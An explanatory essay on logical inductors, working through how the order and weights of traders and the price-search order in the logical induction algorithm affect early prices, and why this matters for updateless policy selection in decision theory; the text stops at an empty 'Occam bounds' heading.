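# How the Order and Weights of Traders Shape a Logical Inductor's Beliefs

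## Logical inductors and policies chosen early

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the idea. The paper's algorithm runs a market in which small programs, called traders, bet on these statements, and the market prices serve as the probabilities. The algorithm gives more weight to traders nearer the top of a list. Every such list leads to the same long-run guarantees, but the prices on any given day depend on which traders came first. This matters to decision theory because one proposed kind of agent uses early prices to decide how it will behave, and then keeps to that decision.

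### Uncertainty about mathematical facts

Most people, asked for the 10^100th digit of π, would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that this is odd because the digit is fixed, not random. It is unknown only because nobody has the computing power to calculate it. This is called logical uncertainty.

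Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish logical uncertainty from the more familiar kind with the example of a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we did not see. Or we might be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, and we have not done the calculation. We have to look at the coin to settle the first question, but we only have to think for longer to settle the second.

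Ordinary probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that it is a 7, in the logician's sense of "implies", and anyone who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Yuan states the problem more generally. Probabilities are coherent if they give 1 to logical truths, give equal values to equivalent statements, and split correctly into cases, so that P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ). Once we accept the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth, so it must have probability 1 from the start. A coherent reasoner can be unsure only about statements that the axioms leave undecided, and the axioms decide every digit of π.

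The usual defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument that a bookmaker can offer an incoherent reasoner bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. This standard is too demanding for logical uncertainty, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem the reasoner has not yet proved can offer such bets. Earlier writers suggested relaxing the law about implication until somebody proves the implication, but this leaves open the main question of what the probabilities should be before then. Garrabrant and colleagues kept the Dutch book argument but limited what the bookmaker can do.

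### The market

A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. Its price on day n, written P_n(φ), lies between 0 and 1, and we read it as the probability of φ on that day. The prices on a given day make up a belief state. In the 2016 algorithm, a belief state is a finite list of sentences and prices, and any sentence not yet on the list has price 0.

The market runs alongside a deductive process, a program that publishes more proved sentences each day and never withdraws one. On day n, the standard example publishes every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. This process is slow and mechanical, and the aim is for the prices to reflect its results before it publishes them.

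At any given time the deductive process has settled very few sentences, so we use plausible worlds to value a trader's shares. A plausible world on day n assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that respects the words "and", "or" and "not" and makes everything published so far true. It need not be mathematically possible. For example, a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is a 3 stays plausible until the published theorems rule it out.

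Valuing shares this way lets a trader profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

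A trader is a program that each day outputs how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. It trades at the posted prices. The function must be continuous, so that a small change in prices changes the order only a little. Without this requirement, a trader could exploit a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. It would buy χ at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, making money whatever price the market chose. A continuous trader has to pass gradually from buying to selling, so it does neither at some price in between.

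### The logical induction criterion

We can now say what it means to beat the market. Take a trader's net worth after n days, cash and shares together, as valued by one of the worlds plausible on day n. Now collect these values for every n and every such world. The trader exploits the market if the collection has a lower bound and no upper bound, so that its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. The criterion is then:

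*A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process.*

A trader is "efficiently computable" if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A market that meets the criterion is a logical inductor.

Suppose, for example, that every day the market prices φ at 40 cents and not-φ at 45 cents, and a trader buys one share of each for a total of 85 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the pair is worth $1 whether or not anyone ever settles φ, and the trader gains 15 cents each day. After n days it has gained 0.15 × n dollars without ever risking a loss, so it exploits the market.

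By contrast, a trader might buy one share of φ alone each day at 50 cents, where φ is a sentence that the deductive process never settles. This trader gains 50 cents a day in the worlds where φ is true and loses 50 cents a day in the worlds where φ is false. Because the trades continue forever, its possible losses have no limit, so it does not exploit the market even if φ is true.

The first trader's rule, "buy one share of each if the prices sum to less than 1", must be changed because it is not continuous. Let the gap g be 1 − P_n(φ) − P_n(not-φ) when this is positive and 0 otherwise, and let the trader buy g shares of each sentence. It then earns g² dollars that day in every plausible world, or 2.25 cents when the gap is 15 cents. The trader exploits the market exactly when these squared gaps add up to infinity, so in a logical inductor their sum must be finite and the gap must shrink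 towards zero.

The same calculation shows how much the criterion permits early on. The gap could stay at 15 cents for the market's first million days and then close for good. The trader would have made $22,500 and would make nothing more. Because its gains are bounded, it has not exploited the market, so its profits don't rule out the market being a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, by pooling the traders on a list into one large trader and finding prices at which it does not want to trade. They also derived many guarantees from the criterion alone. The main ones are these:

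- **Convergence.** The price of every sentence settles down to a limit, since otherwise a trader could buy low and sell high for ever.
- **Coherence in the limit.** The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0.
- **Timely learning of provable patterns.** If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, then P_n(φ_n) approaches 1, however long the proofs are.

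The third lets prices become accurate before a proof is available. Suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. The only way to prove it for input n is to run the program until it finishes, which may be long after day n. The sentence "on input n the output is 0, 1 or 2" is still easy to write down, and for all large enough n its price will be close to 1 by day n. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n approaches 0.1 as n grows.

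Garrabrant and colleagues say that all of these properties hold asymptotically, "with poor convergence bounds", or only in the limit, so none of them determines the price of a given sentence on day 20.

### Why an agent might act on early beliefs

The main reason for an agent to use earlier prices, even though later ones rest on more computation, comes from a thought experiment in *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), posted on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this literature appeared. Omega, who never lies and predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. The coin comes up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would have paid after tails.

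Once the coin has landed tails, paying only costs you $100. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying had an expected value of −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing. If you had known about the game in advance, you would have wanted to commit to paying.

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov (2009) then replaced the coin with a digit of π. Omega reports that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8, which is even, and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over $100 if it were even. Before working out the digit, you would have given even and odd the same probability, so the calculation gives the same result as it did for the coin. Unlike the coin toss, though, the digit could never have come out differently.

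People disagree about whether this version is well defined. One reader asked whether you should also pay if Omega's condition were that the number 0 is even, and how Omega could work out what you would do if 0 were odd. The same reader noted that the problem disappears if Omega instead asks what you would do if somebody *told* you that the digit was odd, because Omega can answer that by running your program on that input. Nesov replied that the cases of the digit and the number 0 differ in degree. Knowledge of a remote digit is confined to one part of a mind, so we can imagine changing it and leaving everything else alone, while the parity of small numbers is connected to nearly everything. The reader's version is enough for an agent that runs a logical inductor, since we can feed different prices into the agent's program and see what it does.

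An agent that pays in these cases is making an updateless choice. It chooses a policy, a rule for how to respond to whatever it later learns, using the beliefs it held before learning anything. In 2009, Wei Dai proposed a decision theory built on this idea. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) contrasts it with the two standard accounts, causal and evidential decision theory, under which an agent judges each action by its present beliefs and refuses to pay Omega once the coin has landed.

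The entry also explains why an agent should choose a whole policy rather than one action at a time. Suppose we toss a coin, show it to an agent, and offer it a choice of $10 or $20, but pay nothing if it would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. An agent that picks each response separately may settle on $10 because it expects that it would have picked $10 on seeing the other side. An agent that compares whole policies takes $20 whichever side it sees.

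People disagree about whether paying Omega is reasonable. Demski (2018), in *Two Types of Updatelessness*, observes that the increase in expected value goes to other possible selves, in whom the agent that has to pay no longer believes. This is a real drawback of the view. But in other problems the agent itself gets the benefit. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, a predictor puts money in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box and leave behind a smaller sum. The agent has more computing power than the predictor and can see exactly what the predictor will do. By the time the agent chooses, it therefore knows what is in the box, and taking both sums looks better. A predictor that expects this leaves the box empty. The agent would have done better to settle on a policy of taking only the box, at a stage early enough for the predictor to follow the reasoning.

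An agent that handles the π version correctly has to be *logically* updateless. It has to choose its policy using the beliefs it held before it computed certain mathematical facts, and then keep to that policy. *Should Logical Probabilities Be Updateless Too?* (2012) argued that consistency seems to require an unchanging "logical prior", and that an agent with such a prior would keep paying Omega even when the digit had become as obvious to it as 2+2=4.

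It was not clear where a logical inductor would find a prior of this kind. A Bayesian reasoner can always go back to the probabilities it started from, but Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, wrote that a logical inductor's beliefs do not have this form, and named the lack of updatelessness about computations as one of the two obstacles. A logical inductor does have a record of its earlier days.

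### Policy selection

Later in the same year Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed to use that record. An agent that has to act on day n first looks at the prices of a much earlier day, f(n), and uses them to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the prices of day n as its input and returns an action. The agent then runs it on the prices of day n. Early beliefs thus decide how to use the late beliefs, and the late beliefs supply the information. With m standing for f(n), the chosen policy is the p that maximises

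E_m( U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p ),

where E_m is the expected value according to the prices of day m and U(x) is how well things go for the agent that acts on day x. The formula has an unspecified x where we would expect n because n may be so large a number that sentences about it are not yet on the market on day m. The agent therefore asks which policy does best for whichever agents choose theirs on day m. Now and then it picks a policy at random, so that the market gets evidence about policies it would otherwise never try.

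Demski gives the logarithm as an example of a suitable f. If we take logarithms to base 2 and round, an agent acting on day 1,000,000 chooses its policy using the prices of day 20, and an agent acting on day 1,000,000,000,000 uses those of day 40.

In Omega's game with a digit of π, let q be the price of "the digit is even" on the day the agent chooses its policy. Paying when asked has an expected value of −100q + 10,000(1 − q) dollars, and refusing has an expected value of zero, so paying is better as long as q is below 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99. An agent that chooses before anyone has computed the digit should have q near 0.5, and it will adopt the policy of paying. If it chooses after the computation, q is close to 1 and it will refuse. The margin is this wide only because the prize is so large. If Omega offered $110 instead of $10,000, paying would be better only for q below 110/210,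 or about 0.52, and a few cents' difference in one early price would reverse the policy.

The cut-off is the day whose prices the agent uses to choose its policy. With a fixed cut-off, the agent chooses once, from the prices P_m on a single day m, and applies the result on every later day. With a growing cut-off, Demski's f(n), the day moves forward as n does, but much more slowly. In both cases, a policy that the agent does not reconsider after the cut-off is a frozen policy. Demski calls it "locked-in", and regrets that the method doesn't explain how an agent could keep thinking about which policy to follow.

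If Omega comes back, an agent with a fixed cut-off that had not computed the 10,000th digit by day m will pay every time Omega asks about that digit, much as the 2012 post described. With a growing cut-off, the agent refuses once f(n) passes the day on which the market learned the digit. It keeps paying only if Omega moves to harder and harder digits, each of which the market has still not learned by day f(n). Demski offers no principled answer to how fast f should grow.

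The guarantees about the limit are also more useful for a growing cut-off than for a fixed one. Under a growing cut-off, f(n) goes to infinity along with n, so whatever holds of the prices in the limit will eventually hold of the prices that choose the policy, only later than it otherwise would. Under a fixed cut-off, the prices on day m always choose the policy, and convergence and coherence in the limit are compatible with almost any prices on that day, as the market with its million days of bad prices showed. Even under a growing cut-off, the policy that governs any one decision comes from the prices of one finite day, which may be day 20 for an agent acting on day 1,000,000.

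The published theorems account for part of those prices, and few have been published by an early day. The traders account for the rest, and the criterion does not specify which traders to list or the order in which the algorithm should add them. Two programmers could list the same traders in different orders, and each would have a logical inductor with every guarantee described above. This leaves open how much the order of the list, rather than the mathematics, would determine the policies their agents chose from the prices of day 20.

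## How order and weights enter the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction algorithm (LIA) computes each day's prices using three routines. Budgeter limits how much each trader can lose. TradingFirm combines the limited traders into one large trader, and MarketMaker searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing. To run LIA, a programmer has to supply a list of traders and a list of possible prices for MarketMaker to search. Both lists affect the early prices, and in the first few days the list of prices can matter more.

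### Listing the traders

LIA needs a list that includes every efficiently computable trader, but no general method can determine whether a program will always finish in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore list pairs, each made up of a Turing machine (a program in a simple standard form) and a polynomial time limit, such as n² + 3. On day n, LIA runs the kth machine on the input n for as many steps as its polynomial allows. If the machine finishes in time and outputs a valid trading strategy, the kth trader follows that strategy. Otherwise, the trader doesn't trade that day.

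Many of these pairs never trade, because the machine runs forever or outputs something that isn't a strategy. A list that starts with the shortest machines could well begin with many such pairs, and the market would have no trades until the list reached a pair that trades. Every genuine trader appears infinitely often, because we can add idle instructions to its program or raise its time limit without changing what it buys and sells.

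### Limiting the losses

LIA can't simply add the traders together, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel out another's gains. Budgeter therefore takes a trader and a whole number of dollars, b, and produces a copy of the trader that can never be down by more than b dollars in any plausible world.

Each day, Budgeter calculates how much money the copy has left in each plausible world, which is b plus the net gain or loss from the trader's past trades there. If the new order could lose more than that in any plausible world, Budgeter shrinks the whole order until the copy can afford it in all of them. For example, if the copy has 4 cents left in some world and the order could lose 16 cents there, the copy places a quarter of the order.

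Budgeter is stricter if the trader's full orders would already have left it down b dollars or more in a world that was plausible at the time. It then stops the copy from trading for good, even if the deductive process later rules that world out.

### Adding the traders together

Each trader enters TradingFirm's sum many times, once with a budget of $1, once with $2, and so on. No single budget would suit every trader, because a trader might have to be $50 down before it starts to win, and a copy with a smaller budget would already have stopped. TradingFirm scales the copies and adds them up:

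TradingFirm's order on day n = Σ_k Σ_b 2^(-k-b) × (order of trader k with budget b).

The sum over budgets has infinitely many terms, but a trader can have risked only a limited amount by day n. All copies above some budget therefore make the same trades, and LIA can add them in one step. The kth trader cannot trade before day k, so its place on the list determines both its weight and the first day it can trade.

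While no budget is running short, all copies of the kth trader place the same order, and their factors add up to 2^(-k). To find the most the trader can lose, we multiply each copy's budget by its factor and add:

2^(-k) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + ...) = 2^(-k) × 2 = 2^(1-k) dollars.

The first trader on the list can therefore lose up to $1, the second up to 50 cents, and the whole list up to $2. The first trader has half of the money, and the first ten have 99.9% of it. The 20th trader, which enters on day 20, can lose up to about two millionths of a dollar. These are the starting limits, and a trader that has made money can also stake its gains.

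A trader's repeated appearances further down the list make little difference. If it first appears in place k, the places below k together hold only another 2^(1-k) dollars, so the repeats can at most double its stake. Losses matter more, because each time a trader's possible losses reach another whole dollar, one more copy stops and the total weight of the remaining copies halves, just as it would if the trader moved down one place. For example, a trader that started at the top and whose possible losses have reached $50 has the same weight as a trader in 51st place with no losses.

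### Finding the prices

MarketMaker sets prices for only this one large trader, and it can compute in advance how the trader's order will depend on them. Suppose that at a price of p the trader would buy T(p) shares of φ, where a negative number means selling. A fixed point is a price that stays the same when p is replaced with p + T(p), or with the nearer of 0 and 1 if p + T(p) falls outside that range. At a fixed point, the trader either doesn't trade, buys at exactly $1, or sells at exactly $0. Since a share always pays between $0 and $1, the trader makes no money in any world.

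When the trader trades several sentences, the rule adjusts all their prices together, because the order for one sentence may depend on the price of another. The construction requires orders to change continuously with prices. This makes the rule continuous, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it has at least one fixed point.

The prices at the exact fixed point may not be fractions, so a program may not be able to write them down. On day n, MarketMaker therefore accepts any prices at which the large trader would gain no more than 2^(-n) dollars in any world. These amounts add up to $1 over all days, so the large trader can never gain more than $1 in total and can't exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no trader on the list can exploit it either, whatever the order of the list.

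### Two traders in either order

We can see how the order of traders affects prices by working through an example with two invented traders. Both trade only φ, a sentence the deductive process has not settled, and nobody else trades it. At a price of p, trader A buys 0.8 − p shares, which means it sells when the price is above 80 cents. Trader B buys 0.2 − p shares. For now, we assume MarketMaker finds the fixed point exactly.

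If A is at the top of the list and B comes next, A trades alone on day 1 and the price is 0.8. On day 2, A has a weight of 1/2 and B has a weight of 1/4, so the price solves

1/2 × (0.8 − p) + 1/4 × (0.2 − p) = 0,

which gives 0.6. If B is at the top instead, the price is 0.2 on day 1 and 0.4 on day 2. The two markets have the same traders and the same published theorems, and yet their day-2 prices fall on either side of 0.52, the price at which an agent in Omega's $110 game changes its policy.

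The same calculation works for a longer list. If each trader orders its target price minus p, and no budget is running short, the price is a weighted average of the targets of all the traders that have entered. On day 20, the top trader's target has about half the total weight and the 20th trader's has about a millionth. If their targets are 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, swapping the two traders in the list lowers the day-20 price by about 0.3.

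A trader low on the list could try to make up for its small weight by placing larger orders. Suppose B's orders are 128 times as large as before. In second place, B now brings the day-2 price down to 0.21. In eighth place it has a weight of 1/256, so its scaled orders are half of 0.2 − p, just as A's are half of 0.8 − p. Without budgets, the price on day 8 would be 0.5. But a trader in eighth place can lose only 1/128 of a dollar, so Budgeter shrinks B's orders and the price is 0.74. B has then used up almost all its money, and on day 9 the price is back at about 0.8.

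When traders bet all their money, the price depends only on how much each of them has. *Market Logic I*, a LessWrong essay, gives an example from a simplified version of this kind of market. Alice has 70 cents and wants to buy a good whose price can never exceed $1, while Bob has 30 cents and wants to bet against it. At a price of 70 cents, Alice spends all her money on one share. Bob receives her 70 cents for taking the other side, and adding his own 30 cents gives him the $1 he might have to pay. The price therefore equals Alice's fraction of the total money. In LIA, suppose A and B both waited until day 2 and then bet everything, A on φ and B against it. The price of φ would be 2/3 if A were at the top of the list and 1/3 if B were.

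### How theorems reach the prices

The price of φ does not stay at 0.6 even if A and B never change their strategies, because their budgets run down. With A at the top, B sells 0.4 shares at 60 cents every day. B loses 16 cents a day if φ is true, so its $1 copy reaches its limit on day 8. B's weight falls from 1/4 to 1/8, and the price rises to 0.68 by day 9. A risks less, starting at 12 cents a day, so its $1 copy lasts until day 11. A's weight then halves too, and the price returns to 0.6 on day 12.

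The deductive process affects the prices only through these budgets. MarketMaker does not use published theorems, since it checks the large trader's gains in every world, including those the theorems have ruled out. Suppose the deductive process publishes φ on day 3. A and B place the same orders as before, so the price that day is still 0.6. But Budgeter now considers only worlds in which φ is true, so A can no longer lose money on its shares, while B's losses keep using up its copies one by one. The price still reaches 0.68 on day 9, but then rises to about 0.73 on day 15.

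With B at the top of the list, the price is still 0.4 on day 9, six days after the deductive process published φ, and it reaches 0.5 on day 11. If nobody else ever traded φ, the price would never go above A's target of 0.8 in either market. Bringing it close to 1 takes another trader, for example one that buys any published theorem that costs less than $1. The list contains such traders, but their places on it determine when they enter and how much money they have.

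### The list of prices

MarketMaker actually goes through a list of all belief states whose prices are fractions and posts the first one that passes its test, rather than finding the fixed point exactly as we have assumed so far. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2024) describes this as a brute-force search through the fractions in Farey order, which lists those with small denominators first.

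On day 1 every price of φ from 0 to 1 passes the test. The test allows the large trader to gain up to 50 cents, and with A at the top the trader orders 1/2 × (0.8 − p) shares, so it can never gain more than 40 cents. On day 2 the limit is 25 cents, and with A still at the top the trader orders 3/4 × (0.6 − p) shares. It gains 3/4 × (0.6 − p)(1 − p) if φ is true and 3/4 × (p − 0.6)p if φ is false. Both are within the limit for any price between about 0.19 and 0.95. With B at the top, any price between about 0.05 and 0.81 passes.

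Suppose that MarketMaker tries the prices 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, in order of their denominators. It then posts the prices in the last two columns of this table:

| Day | Exact price, A at top | Exact price, B at top | Posted price, A at top | Posted price, B at top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
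| 5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For the first four days, the posted prices are the same whichever trader is at the top. The order starts to affect them on day 5, when the limit first falls below 3.75 cents, the amount the large trader can gain at a price of 0.5.

A different list of prices could reverse the effect of the traders' order. On day 2, MarketMaker posts 0.2 if A is at the top and the search starts with 0.2, and 0.8 if B is at the top and the search starts with 0.8.

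The limit halves every day, so for traders like A and B the search order soon has little effect on the price. If they made their first trades on day 10, with their budgets untouched and A at the top, every price that passed would be within 0.004 of 0.6. But with some traders, the search order matters however small the limit is. Suppose the only trader in φ orders p − 0.5 shares, so that it buys when the price is high and sells when it is low. Prices of 0, 0.5 and 1 are then all exact fixed points, so all three pass on any day, and MarketMaker posts whichever it checks first.

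The order of the traders also determines which sentences can have a price above 0, because MarketMaker gives a price of 0 to every sentence that the large trader doesn't trade. On day 20, only sentences that the first 20 traders trade can have a price above 0. If none of these traders trades "1+1=2" or its negation, both have a price of 0 that day, even if the deductive process published "1+1=2" long before.

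### Other choices in the design

Garrabrant and colleagues write that LIA's running time is not fully specified because it "depends heavily on the particular enumerations of traders and rational numbers". The same two enumerations also determine the early prices.

The programmer can also choose the weights. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's restatement of the algorithm lets each trader start with any sum of money, as long as the total is finite. Under the same rule, we could replace the factor 2^(-k) with equal weights for the first thousand traders and falling weights after that. The day-2 price would then be exactly 0.5 whether A or B came first, but the day-1 price would still be 0.8 or 0.2 because only one of them would be trading. If each weight were instead a tenth of the one before, the day-2 price would be about 0.75 with A first and about 0.25 with B first.

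Their version also differs from LIA in how it uses a trader's starting money. The money limits the trader's losses but does not scale down its orders, and the algorithm cancels an order the trader can't afford instead of shrinking it. Suppose the first of A and B starts with $1 and the other with 50 cents, the amounts they can lose in LIA. Both can afford their full orders on day 2, so the price is 0.5 whichever trader comes first. In LIA, the same traders and money would give a price of 0.6 or 0.4, depending on which comes first.

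Two further choices affect which traders are on the list: the limit on their running time and the operations they may use in their orders. Garrabrant and colleagues say their framework does not require the limit to be polynomial time. A stricter limit, such as a number of steps proportional to n², would give an inductor that runs faster but learns less. They also call the exact set of operations, which includes addition, multiplication and taking the larger of two numbers, "somewhat arbitrary".

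### Inductors not built by LIA

A programmer may not be able to avoid these choices by using an algorithm other than LIA to meet the logical induction criterion. In *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction*, published on the AI Alignment Forum, johnswentworth argues that any logical inductor's prices are also the prices of some market in which every efficient trader takes part.

The proof starts from the inductor's prices and adds up what all the efficient traders, each with a budget, would order at those prices. It then introduces one more trader, M, which places the opposite order every day. The orders cancel, so the market clears at the prices we started from. M loses whatever the others gain, so the proof also has to show that M never runs out of money. If the market had only one other trader, this would follow from the criterion, because no efficient trader can exploit a logical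 inductor. The other trader's gains would have an upper limit, and we could give M a budget larger than that limit.

johnswentworth extends this to infinitely many traders on the condition that their budgets have a finite total. That condition limits what the traders can lose together, but M needs a limit on what they can gain. Each trader's gains have their own limit, and these limits could grow so quickly down the list that the total has none. We can repair the argument by choosing the weights to suit the inductor, with very small weights for traders whose gains could be very large.

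A reader of the essay pointed out that LIA's own market does not have this form, since it has a large trader and a MarketMaker but no trader on the other side. The reader also said that we could give it this form by adding a trader that does the opposite of the large one.

The theorem lets us describe the same logical inductor with traders in different orders, so it does not imply that every inductor contains a hidden list of traders whose order we could recover from its prices. Suppose an inductor built in a quite different way gives φ a price of 0.3 on day 2. We can describe it as a market with A at the top, B next, and an M that sells 0.225 shares of φ that day. We can also put B at the top and have M sell 0.075 shares. Similarly, we can swap the weights of any finite number of traders and adjust M to match.

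The theorem doesn't give us a new way to find prices either, because we need the inductor's prices before we can work out what M should order. It also doesn't make the early prices less arbitrary. johnswentworth describes the choice of M as "a huge degree of freedom", and M may have more money than all the other traders combined. An algorithm that doesn't use LIA's lists still needs some other way to set its early prices, and if these differ from the prices the listed traders would produce, M's orders account for the difference.

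## The case that the order is harmless

A programmer who runs LIA can change the order and the weights almost freely and still get a logical inductor with all the usual guarantees, because the proof that LIA works assumes very little about either.

### What the proof needs from the weights

To prove that no trader exploits LIA, Garrabrant and colleagues follow one trader's profits through the algorithm. Suppose an efficient trader, kth in the order, exploits the market. Keeping it out until day k changes its net worth by no more than a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market. Its losses are limited, so some whole number of dollars, b, is larger than the most it is ever down. Budgeter never interferes with the copy of the trader that has budget b, so that copy exploits the market too.

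The copy's orders enter TradingFirm's sum with a factor of 2^(-k-b), and the other copies can't lose more than $2 between them, so in every plausible world

TradingFirm's gain ≥ 2^(-k-b) × (the copy's gain) − 2.

MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's gain below $1. TradingFirm's gain could grow without limit if the copy's could, so the copy's gain must be bounded too. It can never exceed 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars, so the trader does not exploit the market.

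The argument uses only two facts about the factors 2^(-k-b). Each one is positive, since otherwise the copy's gains would add nothing to TradingFirm's. And when we multiply every budget by its factor, the results have a finite sum, since otherwise the other traders' losses could cancel out any gain. Now let w(k,b) be any other set of positive factors, and let L be the sum of w(k,b) × b over all k and b. If L is finite, the same steps give

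the copy's gain ≤ (1 + L) / w(k,b).

This limit may be very large for a trader far down the list, but it is finite for every trader, which is all the criterion requires.

TradingFirm must also be able to compute its order, so LIA combines all of a trader's copies with budgets above some amount C. Their factors add up to 2^(-k-C). A programmer who chooses different factors needs a way to calculate the corresponding sum. One simple method is to set w(k,b) = v(k) × 2^(-b), where the v(k) are computable positive fractions with a finite sum. The factors for budgets above C then add up to v(k) × 2^(-C).

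The proof assumes even less about the order, only that a program can produce the list and that every efficient trader appears on it somewhere. We would still have a logical inductor if we reversed the first million places, or gave the kth trader a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) instead of 2^(-k). These weights also add up to 1, so the traders could still lose $2 in total. We could not give every trader the same weight, because L would then be infinite.

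The same holds for markets that are not about logic. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) replaces the sentences with a sequence of observations, which may be random, and the traders with gamblers who bet against a forecaster. Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of gamblers, some forecaster prevents every gambler with a finite budget from making an infinite profit. The theorem places no condition on the order of the gamblers.

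The limit on the traders' running time is another arbitrary choice, and *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* shows that one inductor can be used for several limits. If we keep only an ordinary logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (the nth being day 2^(2^n)), those prices form a logical inductor for traders that may use exponential time. If an exponential-time trader could exploit them, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original market by making the same trades on those days and none on the others. It would have enough time because its limit on the nth of those days is a polynomial in 2^(2^n), which eventually exceeds any exponential-time limit for n.

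### A day of ruined prices

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Their example is a logical inductor with every price set to 0 on day 23. As in the market with a million days of bad prices, a trader can profit from this for only a limited time, so the trader doesn't exploit the market.

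The proof has to deal with traders that use old prices. For example, a trader might decide how many shares to buy every day by looking up the price of φ on day 1. Changing that one price would change all its later orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore start with a trader that exploits one market and write that market's prices for the affected days into its program as constants. The new trader places the same orders in the other market as the old trader did in the first. After the affected days, it also trades at the same prices. The two traders' net worths can differ only by what they gained or lost on the affected days, so the new trader exploits the other market.

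In this theorem, the prices after day 23 stay as they were. LIA would also recover if it posted the ruined prices itself and calculated its later prices from that record. Some traders would then have more money to bet with after day 23. TradingFirm's total gain might exceed $1, but only by what it gained on that day.

The theorem applies to the order of the list. If we take the market with trader A at the top and replace its first million days of prices with those from the market with trader B at the top, the result is still a logical inductor. The same is true of the opposite replacement. The criterion therefore gives no reason to prefer either list's early prices, although an agent that fixed its policy on day 23 would have to use whatever prices the market had that day.

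Garrabrant and colleagues accept that logical inductors break Cromwell's rule, which says that a reasoner should give probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that are logically false or true. The rule exists because a Bayesian who gives a statement a probability of 0 can never raise it, whatever the evidence. A logical inductor can raise a price of 0, and in the limit it gives every sentence that the axioms leave undecided a price strictly between 0 and 1, even if that price was 0 on many earlier days.

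### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction, a method from the 1960s for predicting a sequence of 0s and 1s, also depends on an arbitrary choice of universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Most people in the field regard this choice as harmless. The method feeds the computer random bits from coin tosses, and the prior probability of a string x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x. The tosses produce any given 10-bit program with probability 2^(-10), so short programs count for more than long ones. But a program that is short on one universal computer may be longer on another, so the prior probability of a string can depend on which computer is used.

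Suppose that a program of c bits makes a second computer imitate the first. The second computer's random bits start with this program with a probability of 2^(-c), and from then on it behaves just as the first would. If M_1 and M_2 are the two priors, then

M_2(x) ≥ 2^(-c) × M_1(x)

for every string x. The same argument works in the other direction with a different c, so the two priors agree up to a constant factor.

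We can also describe these priors in a form closer to LIA. A universal mixture is a weighted sum over a list of all hypotheses of a certain computable kind, with every weight positive. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, prove that the universal mixtures are exactly the priors that come from universal computers. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) adds that we can get every one of these priors from a single list by changing its weights. In Solomonoff induction, then, choosing a list and its weights is equivalent to choosing a universal computer.

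We can measure the effect of a constant factor by giving a predictor a penalty of log2(1/p) bits each time it assigned probability p to what happened next. With a factor of 2^(-1000), the second computer's total penalty is at most 1,000 bits more than the first's, however long the sequence, so the average extra penalty per prediction falls towards zero. A similar limit applies to each hypothesis on the list. According to *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, the prior probability of a string is at least 2^(-K) times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, where K is the length in bits of the hypothesis's shortest description.

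Even here, the choice is harmless only in the long run. All 1,000 bits of extra loss could come at the start, for example if the predictor gave a probability of 1/1,024 to the truth 100 times in a row. An agent that had to act on one of those predictions would not benefit from more accurate predictions later.

### The Occam bounds

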